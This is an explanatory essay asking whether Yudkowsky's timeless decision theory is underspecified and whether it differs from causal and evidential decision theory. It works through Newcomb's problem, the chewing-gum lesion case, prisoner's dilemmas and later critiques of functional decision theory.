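# Is Timeless Decision Theory Underspecified, and Do the Main Decision Theories Differ in More Than Name?

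## The decision problems, the theories and the two disputed claims

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when she is uncertain what each will lead to. Since the late 1970s philosophers have mostly argued over two general answers. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the option with the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it. The two theories give the same answer in nearly all everyday choices but different answers in a small family of thought experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) proposed a third theory (TDT), designed to give the intuitively right answer in cases where CDT or EDT seems to go wrong.

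Some critics hold that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) is missing something it needs to give an answer. Other writers hold that the main decision theories, including TDT, differ only in name. Both claims depend on a detail in the definition of expected utility.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and passing is worth 1 to her, studying and failing −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected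 utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Studying changes how likely she is to pass, so the dominance argument against it fails. One option dominates another when it does better in every state of the world, and idleness does better than studying whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). Much of the disagreement between CDT and EDT theorists is about whether the dominance argument fails for the same reason in harder cases.

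In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A & S)

where the sum runs over a list of states S, exactly one of which obtains. Both camps accept this much. They disagree about "if".

There are two ways to suppose something, and the textbook chapter illustrates them with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. One can add the hypothesis to what one already believes. Hitler did not use such weapons, so something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped him. Or one can ask what would have happened if Germany had built them, and then it is likely that he would have used them and might have won the war. The first is an indicative supposition and the second a subjunctive one. EDT uses the first kind, in the form of ordinary conditional probability, P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A).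 CDT uses the second, here in the form of the probability of the conditional A > S, "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain":

EDT: value of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

CDT: value of A = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. It is not the only one. If the act is tossing a coin, it may be neither true nor false that the coin would land heads, and then the probabilities in the formula do not add up to one. Lewis avoided the difficulty by averaging over what he named dependency hypotheses, K, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now:

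CDT (Lewis): value of A = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the versions of CDT as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold, but the textbook chapter allows that different formulations may not be equivalent.

A theory's supposition rule determines what the agent treats as true when she considers an option, including what changes and what she holds fixed. The choice of rule makes no difference for the student, because studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it.

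### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case in which it does make a difference, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. This version comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she forecast that the agent would one-box.

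| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the 99% hold whichever way the agent chooses. For EDT the relevant numbers are the chances that the box is full given each choice:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

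So an EDT agent takes one box, and by a wide margin. The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. With these sums of money one-boxing has the higher EDT value as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. (There is one exception, which Yudkowsky and Soares note: an agent already certain that she will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, and the conditional probability then has no value.)

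The predictor's accuracy does not affect what CDT recommends. The agent's choice has no causal influence on what is in the box, so she assigns the same probability p to its being full whichever option she considers. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

Those who favour taking one box argue that nearly all earlier one-boxers left with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand, and that the agent can choose which group to join. Those who favour taking both answer that whether the million is in the box is already settled. The textbook chapter supports this with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent knows the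 advice without hearing it. Two-boxers also have a reply to the evidence from past results. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the successful one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum.

Causal decision theorists often add that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this. They concede that one could build an unfair case, such as a predictor that pays only agents who always pick the alphabetically first option. But Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of the act, whatever the reasoning behind it, so an agent of any school can get the million by predictably taking one box. That seems right as a defence of the problem's fairness, but it does not settle whether someone who now faces a full box has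 a reason to forgo the extra $1,000. A causal decision theorist can grant that it would have been wise to become a one-boxer beforehand and still insist that two-boxing is the rational act now.

### The chewing-gum case

Newcomb's problem might suggest that EDT is the better guide for anyone who wants to end up rich, but a second problem, the smoking lesion, counts against EDT. In this imaginary world, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking does them no harm. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

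Yudkowsky replaces cigarettes with chewing gum, which spares the reader from having to forget what is known about tobacco. In his story a first study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, against 10% of those who do not. A second study then identifies a gene that makes people both more prone to abscesses and more inclined to chew, and breaks the death rates down by gene:

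| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum protects people in both rows. It looks dangerous in the first study only because most people who chew have the gene. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The two studies do not quite fit together. Every chewer either has the gene or lacks it, so the death rate among chewers must lie somewhere between 8% and 89%, and no mixture yields 90%. Among non-chewers it must lie between 11% and 99%, which rules out 10%. The slip does no damage to the idea of the case, but a calculation needs numbers that agree. Assume, then, that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry the gene, and that the agent does not know whether she carries it. The chances of death that matter for EDT are:

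Chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

Do not chew: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

An EDT agent who reasons from these figures avoids gum. (Defenders of EDT have a reply, the tickle defence, on which she would already know enough about her own urge to chew for the act to carry no further news.)

Chewing does not affect whether the agent has the gene, so a CDT agent uses the same probability, g, of having it whether or not she chews. Her chance of dying is (8 + 81g)% if she chews and (11 + 88g)% if she does not. If g is one half, these are 48.5% and 55%. Chewing lowers the risk by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on g, so a CDT agent chews.

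The two problems look alike in structure. In each, something the agent's act cannot influence determines almost all of the payoff, the act is correlated with it, and one option carries a small sure benefit. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must treat the problems alike, and so either two-box and smoke or one-box and abstain. Yudkowsky thinks they differ in a way that matters, and Yudkowsky and Soares restate his argument. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made her forecast, because it would cause the million to be there. The same agent would decline a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would do nothing about the lesion. So a predictor differs from a lesion even by causal standards. The argument gives a reason to want a theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but it does not supply one, and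 a causal decision theorist can reply that the commitment and the later act are separate choices.

### Timeless, functional and updateless decision theory

Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent updates on what she has observed, then chooses as if she were setting the output of the abstract computation that her decision carries out. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of her represents that same computation, so supposing a different output means supposing a different forecast, and she takes one box. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene doesn't carry out that computation, so supposing a different output doesn't change the probability that she has the gene, and she chews.

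Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to timeless decision theory, in 2017. An FDT agent asks which output of her own decision function would yield the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent and her predictor are related in this way, whereas the relation between smoking and cancer in the lesion case is merely statistical. Their FDT agent therefore one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion case.

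Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories that began with Wei Dai in 2009. A UDT agent evaluates actions, or whole policies for responding to possible observations, without first updating on what she has observed. A TDT agent does update first, and people who work on these theories regard this as TDT's main defect.

The names TDT and FDT overlap. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, who were then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In it, Abram Demski of MIRI remarks that FDT with updating "is basically TDT", which would make TDT one member of the FDT family. Rob Bensinger, who posted the conversation, disagrees with this usage and takes "FDT" to have meant updateless approaches from the start. Much of the criticism since 2017 is aimed at FDT, and only some of it also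 applies to TDT. An objection to the idea of a computation having a different output would apply to both theories, while an objection to ignoring one's observations would apply only to FDT.

### The two claims

The first claim is that TDT is underspecified. A theory's verdict in a problem is the option or options it permits, and a theory is underspecified if its statement doesn't determine a verdict in some problem its author meant it to cover. The suspected gap is in TDT's supposition rule. A given computation has the output it has as a matter of mathematics, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. An agent whose computation in fact outputs "one box" must still consider what would follow if it output "both boxes". This is a counterpossible, a supposition that could not be true. The usual tools are little help with counterpossibles. Conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability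 zero. On Stalnaker's account of subjunctive conditionals, any conditional with an impossible antecedent is true, so "if the computation had output 'both boxes', the opaque box would have been full" is true, and so is the same sentence with "empty" in place of "full".

A related worry concerns linkage, which is how far another computation's output changes when the agent supposes her own to be different. The answer looks easy for an exact copy. Beckstead raises the hard version in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, asking how a voter would estimate the number of extra votes her candidate gets if her decision counts as settling the decisions of everyone who sufficiently resembles her. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in favour of FDT, acknowledges a gap of this sort. It says that a full specification of the theory "will require a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals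 and algorithmic similarity", but adds that the classic problems can be handled without one. This concession concerns FDT, and whether it extends to TDT depends on what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010.

The second claim is that the theories differ only in name. The textbook formulas can disagree, since one favors an option by $990,000 to $11,000 while another favors the alternative by a fixed $1,000. One way to defend the claim is to argue that no agent who understands her own situation could have those numbers. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI comes close to this argument when he describes CDT as "an uglier thing that gets the same answer in ideal conditions" as EDT, and Demski holds that the two do the same thing in the smoking lesion. Neither makes the full claim, and in the same conversation each names a problem in which he expects versions of the theories to give different answers.

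Another defence is that the theories share a formula and differ only in how they read the word "if", so the readings are rival definitions. James Joyce proved a representation theorem, a result deriving probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, that yields either CDT or EDT depending on how one interprets the probability of a state if the agent acts. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a recent post, describes FDT in the same terms. An FDT agent supposes a different output of her decision function and lets whatever depends logically on that output vary with it. But a shared formula is weak evidence that the theories differ only in their definitions, since two people can use the same equation for the load on a bridge and still disagree, with consequences, about the number to put in it.

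In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Paul Christiano accepts a narrower version of the claim. He agrees that the dispute about updatelessness is largely semantic, with separate communities using the same words differently. His remark does not cover the disagreement between CDT and EDT over Newcomb's problem.

The two claims seem to conflict. Calling TDT another name for EDT or CDT requires a definite TDT to compare with them, and the first claim is that there isn't one. EDT has a verdict in the 99% Newcomb problem that anyone can check by arithmetic. If TDT has no verdict in some problem where EDT has one, they are different theories, but if they are the same theory, EDT's formula already supplies whatever Yudkowsky failed to write down.

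Yet people close to the subject say things that give some support to both sides. Demski answered the voting question by asking how strongly the voter's decision correlates with the decisions of others. He described this as the EDT answer, though he would adjust it by setting some information aside, so he was filling a gap in one theory with the content of another. A second article titled *Causal decision theory*, written from the side of the newer theories (which it groups together as "logical decision theory"), reports that most of their supporters expect the finished theory to look causal, with different counterfactuals in place of the usual ones. It adds that not all the main contributors share this expectation, and that finishing the theory would require a formal account of counterpossibles.

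## How timeless decision theory chooses, and what its paper leaves unstated

The 2010 paper builds TDT from the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Yudkowsky adds one kind of node to these diagrams and changes which node the agent manipulates when she considers an option, but he keeps nearly everything else in Pearl's procedure.

### Causal diagrams and surgery

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Pearl's stock example is a wet pavement. The season affects both whether a sprinkler is running and whether it rains, and either of those wets the pavement. Each node carries a probability for every setting of its direct causes, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

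P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain)

Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but not if she turned it on herself. Pearl represents this difference by "surgery" on the diagram. He deletes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, drops the factor P(sprinkler | season), sets the sprinkler to "on" and leaves the other factors alone. He writes this intervention as do(sprinkler = on).

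CDT fits this framework easily. A CDT agent performs the surgery on her own act. In Newcomb's problem, her character influenced both the forecast and her act, but the surgery cuts the arrow from her character to her act, so the contents of the box stay the same whichever act she considers. An EDT agent conditions on the act without cutting any arrows, so the act remains evidence about her character and therefore about the contents of the box.

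### A node for the answer to a sum

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a blog post from the year before the paper, begins its argument for a new kind of node with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact physical state of each calculator at the start but hasn't worked out the product. She knows everything that will cause either display, so by Pearl's rules, learning about one display should tell her nothing more about the other. Yet if she hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will immediately conclude that the one on Venus shows it too. She didn't know the product, which bears on both displays, so Yudkowsky gives it its own node, with an arrow to each calculator.

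The node also works when a calculator makes an error. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, an observer who allows for the occasional faulty transistor will treat the displays as three noisy readings of one answer and believe the majority.

This is an argument about belief, and a causal decision theorist could accept it without changing her mind about Newcomb's problem. She could draw a node for the output of her own reasoning, with arrows to her act and to the forecast, and still perform surgery on her act alone. TDT departs from CDT by telling her to perform it on the output node. Put together, the procedure runs as follows:

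1. The agent draws a diagram with a node for the unknown output of the computation she is carrying out. Arrows run from it to her own act and to anything else that depends on that output, such as a predictor's simulation of her.
2. She updates on what she knows, including how her own decision process is set up.
3. For each possible output, she sets the node to that output, lets everything downstream of it change, holds the rest fixed and works out the expected utility.
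4. She returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The second step matters because genes and upbringing help determine how a person reasons. Once the agent has taken full account of the starting state of her own computation, she can learn nothing more about her choice from these influences, or about these influences from her choice. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why surgery is legitimate, whereas Pearl's version has the agent pretend that her act has no causes.

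He also thinks Pearl's version can give bad forecasts. A committed two-boxer who believes that half of all boxes are full, and who treats her own box as independent of her act, expects $501,000. But committed two-boxers facing the 99% predictor average $11,000. A careful CDT agent can avoid this error by lowering her estimate of the chance that her box is full once she realises she is a two-boxer, so the example is a stronger objection to a naive use of surgery than to CDT.

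### The two problems worked through

In Newcomb's problem, the output node has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the predictor's model of her. The model's output determines the forecast, which determines what is in the box. If the forecast matches the output node 99% of the time, setting the node to "one box" gives a 99% chance of a full box and setting it to "both boxes" gives a 1% chance, so the expected values are the same as EDT's.

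In the chewing-gum case, the gene has arrows to throat abscesses and to the agent's liking for gum, but no arrow runs from her output back to the gene. Suppose she notices a strong urge to chew and concludes, in the second step, that she has a 90% chance of carrying the gene. Setting the output node to "chew" or "don't chew" doesn't change that 90%. Her risk of dying is then 80.9% if she chews and 90.2% if she doesn't, so she chews. CDT would give the same figures for an agent equally sure that she has the gene.

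TDT's arithmetic matches EDT's in Newcomb's problem and CDT's in the gum problem because the arrows run differently, and Yudkowsky takes the arrows from the stories in the problems. Under TDT, she should avoid gum if an arrow ran from the output node to the gene, and she should take both boxes if the arrow to the forecast were removed.

Drawing an arrow from the agent's output to the predictor's forecast is straightforward when the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. But a predictor could be right 99% of the time by using a rough psychological sketch. Yudkowsky still draws the arrow in that case, and he calls it "somewhat ad-hoc". He also gives no rule for assigning prior probabilities to the outputs of computations. This omission is harmless for the agent's own output, since surgery overrides its prior probability, but it matters when her payoff depends on another computation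 whose answer she doesn't know.

### The missing algorithm

Section 12 of the paper describes the timeless decision procedure in words. Yudkowsky then says he is delaying the formal presentation because he wants to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's proposal of ratifiability.

Jeffrey separated deciding on an act from performing it. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally made it, the act she decided on still looks at least as good as the alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has decided to take one box should think it 99% likely that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so she would want to switch, and her decision isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, she should think the opaque box 99% likely to be empty. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth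 $10,000, so her decision is ratifiable.

Jeffrey's test therefore favours taking both boxes, which is the answer TDT is meant to avoid. Yudkowsky may have intended to apply the test to outputs instead of acts. An agent who had settled on the output "one box" and then supposed the output "both boxes" would also have to suppose a different forecast, so she would see no gain in switching. But this is a guess, because the paper doesn't contain the extra steps. Its last section, Section 13, discusses how a choice can determine a future that is already fixed, and the paper ends without giving the algorithm.

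A reader who wants a formula has to go back to the 2009 post. In the notation used earlier for CDT, and with O for an outcome, it is:

TDT (2009): value of A = Σ P(this computation outputs A > O | rest of the universe) × U(O)

The agent chooses the output A with the highest value. Yudkowsky defines the probability as the result of surgically setting the output node in a causal diagram to A, given everything else the agent knows. The words "this computation" make the formula refer to itself, which he proposes to achieve with the method Kurt Gödel used to construct sentences about themselves. The self-reference lets the agent avoid an endless loop, because she can assume each output in turn and compare the results instead of running her own reasoning to find out what it outputs.

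*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* claims that this formula solves 95% of the Newcomb-like problems Yudkowsky had seen in the literature, provided one sets up the diagram correctly. Most of the difficulty is in setting up the diagram correctly.

### What the user has to supply

Someone applying TDT to a new problem must decide which computations share a node. In Yudkowsky's one-sentence statement of the theory, the agent should choose as though controlling her computation's output, "including the output of all other instantiations and simulations of that computation". This clearly covers an exact copy. But it gives no test for whether two calculators run the same computation if one multiplies 123 by 456 and the other adds 456 to itself 123 times. An agent can also describe her own reasoning narrowly, as this program run on this input, or broadly, as a general way of responding to people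 who predict her, in which case many more people share her node.

The user must also say how strongly to link computations that are only partly alike. The faulty calculator does the same sum as the others and sometimes gets it wrong, so its error rate measures the link. But two people who reason in different ways and usually reach the same conclusion aren't noisy copies of a single computation, so there is no such error rate to measure the link between them.

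A prisoner's dilemma shows how much can depend on this. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 0. Let q be the linkage, here the probability that the other player's choice follows whatever output the agent supposes for herself. When it doesn't follow, the other player cooperates with some fixed probability r. Then:

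Cooperate: 5 × [q + (1 − q)r]

Defect: 1 + 5 × (1 − q)r

Cooperating beats defecting by 5q − 1, whatever the value of r. TDT therefore recommends cooperating if q is above 0.2 and defecting if it is below. For an exact copy, q is 1, so TDT recommends cooperating. For an opponent who has read the same books and grew up in the same town, the 2010 paper provides no way to tell whether q is above or below 0.2.

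The same calculation explains why a loosely justified arrow matters so little in Newcomb's problem. With a million dollars at stake against a thousand, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever q exceeds 0.001, and almost any real dependence of the forecast on the agent's reasoning makes q larger than that. But the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine q. A predictor who simulates the agent might have a linkage of 0.98, which yields 99% accuracy if the remaining forecasts are coin flips. Another predictor might reach the same 99% by testing for a gene that inclines people to take one box. Her linkage is 0, so TDT would recommend taking both boxes.

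Finally, the user must settle what stays fixed when the agent supposes a different output. Once the diagram is complete, surgery determines this, since only things downstream of the altered node change. But it isn't clear which way the arrows between computations should run. Suppose someone sets the node for 123 × 456 to 56,089, one more than the true answer. The node for 124 × 456 might also rise by one, or it might stay at 56,544, depending on whether an arrow runs from the first node to the second. For physical events, experiments and the order in time help to decide where the arrows go, but arithmetic facts have no order in time and nobody can intervene on them.

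*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a post in which Yudkowsky answers a proposal by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, considers an agent that does without arrows. It selects the action that implies, by the agent's own system of inference, the set of facts it most prefers. The agent still has to work out what follows from actions it won't take. If it can prove that it won't take one of them, the difficulty about impossible suppositions returns, because that action then implies every outcome.

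A related question is whether the agent should hold its evidence fixed when it supposes an output. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver who reads faces almost perfectly finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her $100 once he is there. He is now in town and supposes the output "don't pay". If he holds fixed that he is in town, refusing saves him $100. But the rescue depended on a forecast of his output, so it lies downstream of the node. If he lets the rescue change with his output, refusing almost certainly means that the driver left him to die.

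The phrase "given the rest of the universe" in the 2009 formula is unclear about which of these he should do. Pearl's standard method for counterfactuals uses the evidence to update beliefs about the background factors, then performs the surgery and recomputes everything downstream, which here includes the rescue. If the formula is read this way, the hitchhiker pays. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves, so this is probably what Yudkowsky meant, though a reader has to infer it from the answer he wanted.

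### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2009

Yudkowsky acknowledged much of this at the time. He wrote that the theory had "visible incompletenesses" in generating diagrams that contain the uncertain results of computations. He mentioned computations that depend on other computations, computations uncertainly correlated with others, and computations that reason about others abstractly without simulating them. The last group includes human predictors and nearly everyone a real person might have to cooperate with.

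He argued in TDT's defence that CDT is worse off, because causal decision theorists take all their counterfactual probabilities as given, whereas TDT at least starts from the structure that causal diagrams and classical logic provide. He added that working out the causal structure of the real world is as hard as building a full artificial intelligence, and that the story in a philosophical puzzle usually supplies the structure anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a decision theory to supply its own causal diagrams. It is weaker for cases like the half-similar opponent, where two people could agree on every physical fact in the story and still disagree about q.

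Yudkowsky later said that any philosophically competent person who had read the books he cited could reconstruct the theory from the post, and that Wei Dai and some others had done so. This may well be true of the core idea, but it is less plausible for the parts that Yudkowsky himself had called incomplete.

A comment exchange under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* led him to narrow the theory's scope. A commenter described a tournament with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given above. A player submits a program to compete against TDT programs, and each program knows what the others are. Each TDT program has an even chance of meeting another TDT program or the submitted one. If the player submits a CDT program, each TDT program calculates that cooperating would bring an average of 2.5, from 5 half the time and 0 otherwise, while defecting would bring 1 because the other TDT program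 would defect too. So the TDT programs cooperate, the CDT program defects against them, and the player gets 6. If she had submitted a TDT program, everyone would have cooperated and she would have got 5.

Yudkowsky replied that this was an interesting dilemma but outside the class of problems he had designed the theory for. He explained that the original TDT covers cases where the other party's behaviour is a direct function of the agent's own behaviour. Here the TDT programs respond to how the submitted program's choice depends on theirs. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might defect against any CDT program, to discourage people from submitting one. That raises the question of who acts first when each side reasons about the other's policy, which he listed as another open problem.

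The restriction matters for the charge of underspecification. If Yudkowsky describes the theory's scope correctly, the tournament is no evidence against the original theory. But the theory is then also much less ambitious, since most dealings between sophisticated agents involve each responding to how the other reasons.

In the same year Yudkowsky set out several more problems, of different kinds, for which he had no general theory. In one, ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer the excluded four half the pie between them and keep a quarter each, which makes all six members of the new majority better off. Another majority can overturn that division, and so on without end. This looks like a difficulty for any theory of bargaining, not just for TDT.

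Another gap is a regress between agents who predict each other. Each wants to know what the other will do if she adopts a given strategy, but that depends on the other's answer to the same question about her. Two TDT agents in a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma can avoid the regress, because each expects the other to reason in the same way and reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky wasn't sure how to even formulate the general case, and TDT does seem to lack a verdict there.

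TDT gives a verdict in the remaining problem, but Yudkowsky thought it was the wrong one. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she pays the agent $1,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would hand over $1,000 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and she asks for the $1,000. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,500. Once the agent has updated on the result, paying only loses $1,000, so TDT tells the agent to refuse. Yudkowsky thought that the agent should pay and that TDT couldn't give this answer, and his dissatisfaction helped to motivate the updateless theories.

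### The later formulas

Daniel Hintze's thesis *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014) compares TDT with its rivals and argues that it does better than both CDT and EDT, and that UDT does better still. Its reconstruction of TDT comes in substance to this, where s stands for what the agent has observed:

TDT (Hintze): value of a = Σ P(TDT outputs a > O | s) × U(O)

This is close to the 2009 formula, but with the agent's observations in place of the vague "rest of the universe". It makes clear that a TDT agent updates before she chooses. The symbol ">" still stands for a supposition about the output of a computation, and the formula doesn't specify how to evaluate such a supposition.

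Three years later Yudkowsky and Soares wrote out FDT in a form that one can compare line by line with its rivals. In their notation V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent observes, P is her probability distribution and G is a diagram. Each theory picks the action a that gives the highest expected value of V:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

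EDT conditions on the act, CDT performs surgery on the act, and FDT performs surgery on the output of the agent's decision function. FDT also treats the observation x differently. In CDT, EDT and Hintze's version of TDT, the agent conditions on x. In FDT, x is only an input to the function, so the agent asks what follows if her function returns a when given x, without first ruling out the worlds in which she would have seen something else. This is the main change from TDT, and objections to ignoring one's evidence are aimed at it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, although they say this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

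The 2017 paper also drops the steps that had delayed the formal statement in 2010. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT doesn't need ratification procedures. The paper doesn't explain whether Yudkowsky had found a way to do without the extra steps or had stopped thinking they were necessary.

Yudkowsky and Soares also name the relation that the arrows from the output node represent. Two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. This partly settles which computations share a node, because two calculators of different design can compute the same function. But it doesn't quite fit their leading example. They grant that Newcomb's predictor isn't literally implementing the agent's decision function, and say that she has an accurate mental representation of it. If her model is imperfect, they say, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". They don't say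 how to measure the weakening, so FDT leaves the value of q for a half-similar opponent as open as TDT did.

The FDT formula takes the diagram G as an input. Given G, the verdict follows by calculation, and in that sense FDT has the algorithm that the 2010 paper lacked. Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply a general method for constructing G. They leave open how an agent should revise her beliefs on a logically false supposition, and in the meantime use diagrams with the arrows already drawn. MIRI researchers had identified such suppositions as a subject for future work before FDT appeared. Critics have made use of these admissions, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, goes further and explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks its account is wrong as well as incomplete. TDT needs the same diagrams, so it has the same open problem.

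## The case that timeless decision theory is underspecified

Several critics think the missing rule for logically false suppositions is more than an open problem, because without it the theory may give no verdicts. Schwarz argued this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The philosopher William MacAskill called FDT a "promissory note" in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The blogger Bentham's Bulldog went furthest, calling FDT "devoid of genuine content" in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026).

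All three wrote about FDT. Most of what they say about missing content also applies to TDT, though in a few places TDT is either better protected or more exposed. (MacAskill's best-known objection, in which FDT tells an agent to take a box that she knows contains a bomb, assumes that FDT does have a verdict.)

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

As far as Schwarz knows, nobody has a good model of how to suppose something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians do it when they argue by contradiction. For example, if there were a largest prime, we could multiply all the primes together and add one. None of them would divide the result, so there would have to be another prime. Mathematicians accept each step that follows from the supposition until they reach a contradiction. If decision theorists suppose things in the same way, every conclusion follows from an impossible supposition, as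 it does on Stalnaker's account, including Schwarz's example that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would contain a round square.

MacAskill tries the other familiar method, picturing the closest world in which the supposition is true. Using a sum from the FDT paper, he imagines a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Either all of mathematics is different in that world or every statement is true there. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he doubts that such a world would contain atoms, let alone anything the agent cares about.

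Schwarz argues that the agent can't coherently limit the disruption by changing her beliefs about her decision function and keeping her beliefs about elementary arithmetic, because those arithmetical beliefs logically imply the function's real output. She would be certain of some axioms and certain that one of their consequences was false, which violates the laws of probability, since a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT, but the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act. This last point is a problem for the FDT paper's claim and doesn't count against TDT.

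TDT also has a partial answer to the worry about coherence. Yudkowsky introduced the output node to represent something the agent hasn't worked out yet. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but hasn't multiplied 123 by 456 is less than certain of a statement the axioms imply. She breaks the same law of probability, but it would be odd to tell her to stop using probabilities until she has done the multiplication. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position with respect to her own output. There are formal models of this uncertainty, but being uncertain about an output is different from having a rule for changing it. The answer also no longer helps once the agent can prove what she will do.

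Schwarz also asks which of FDT's other outputs stay fixed when an agent supposes that one of them is different. We have a reasonable grasp of what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but the supposition that FDT gives a different answer isn't limited to any time or place. Say that FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and refusing to pay blackmailers. If an agent supposes that it recommends two-boxing instead, does its advice about blackmail stay the same? If that advice can change too, she might reject two-boxing because of the harm that paying blackmailers would do, which has nothing to do with Newcomb's problem.

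A TDT agent can avoid this problem by describing her computation narrowly, as one program run on one input, so that her supposition doesn't change the advice about blackmail. But nothing Yudkowsky wrote requires the narrow description, and the problem returns under a broader one.

Schwarz's Procreation case shows how much can depend on these choices. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would much rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz offers this as a case where FDT agents have worse lives than CDT agents.

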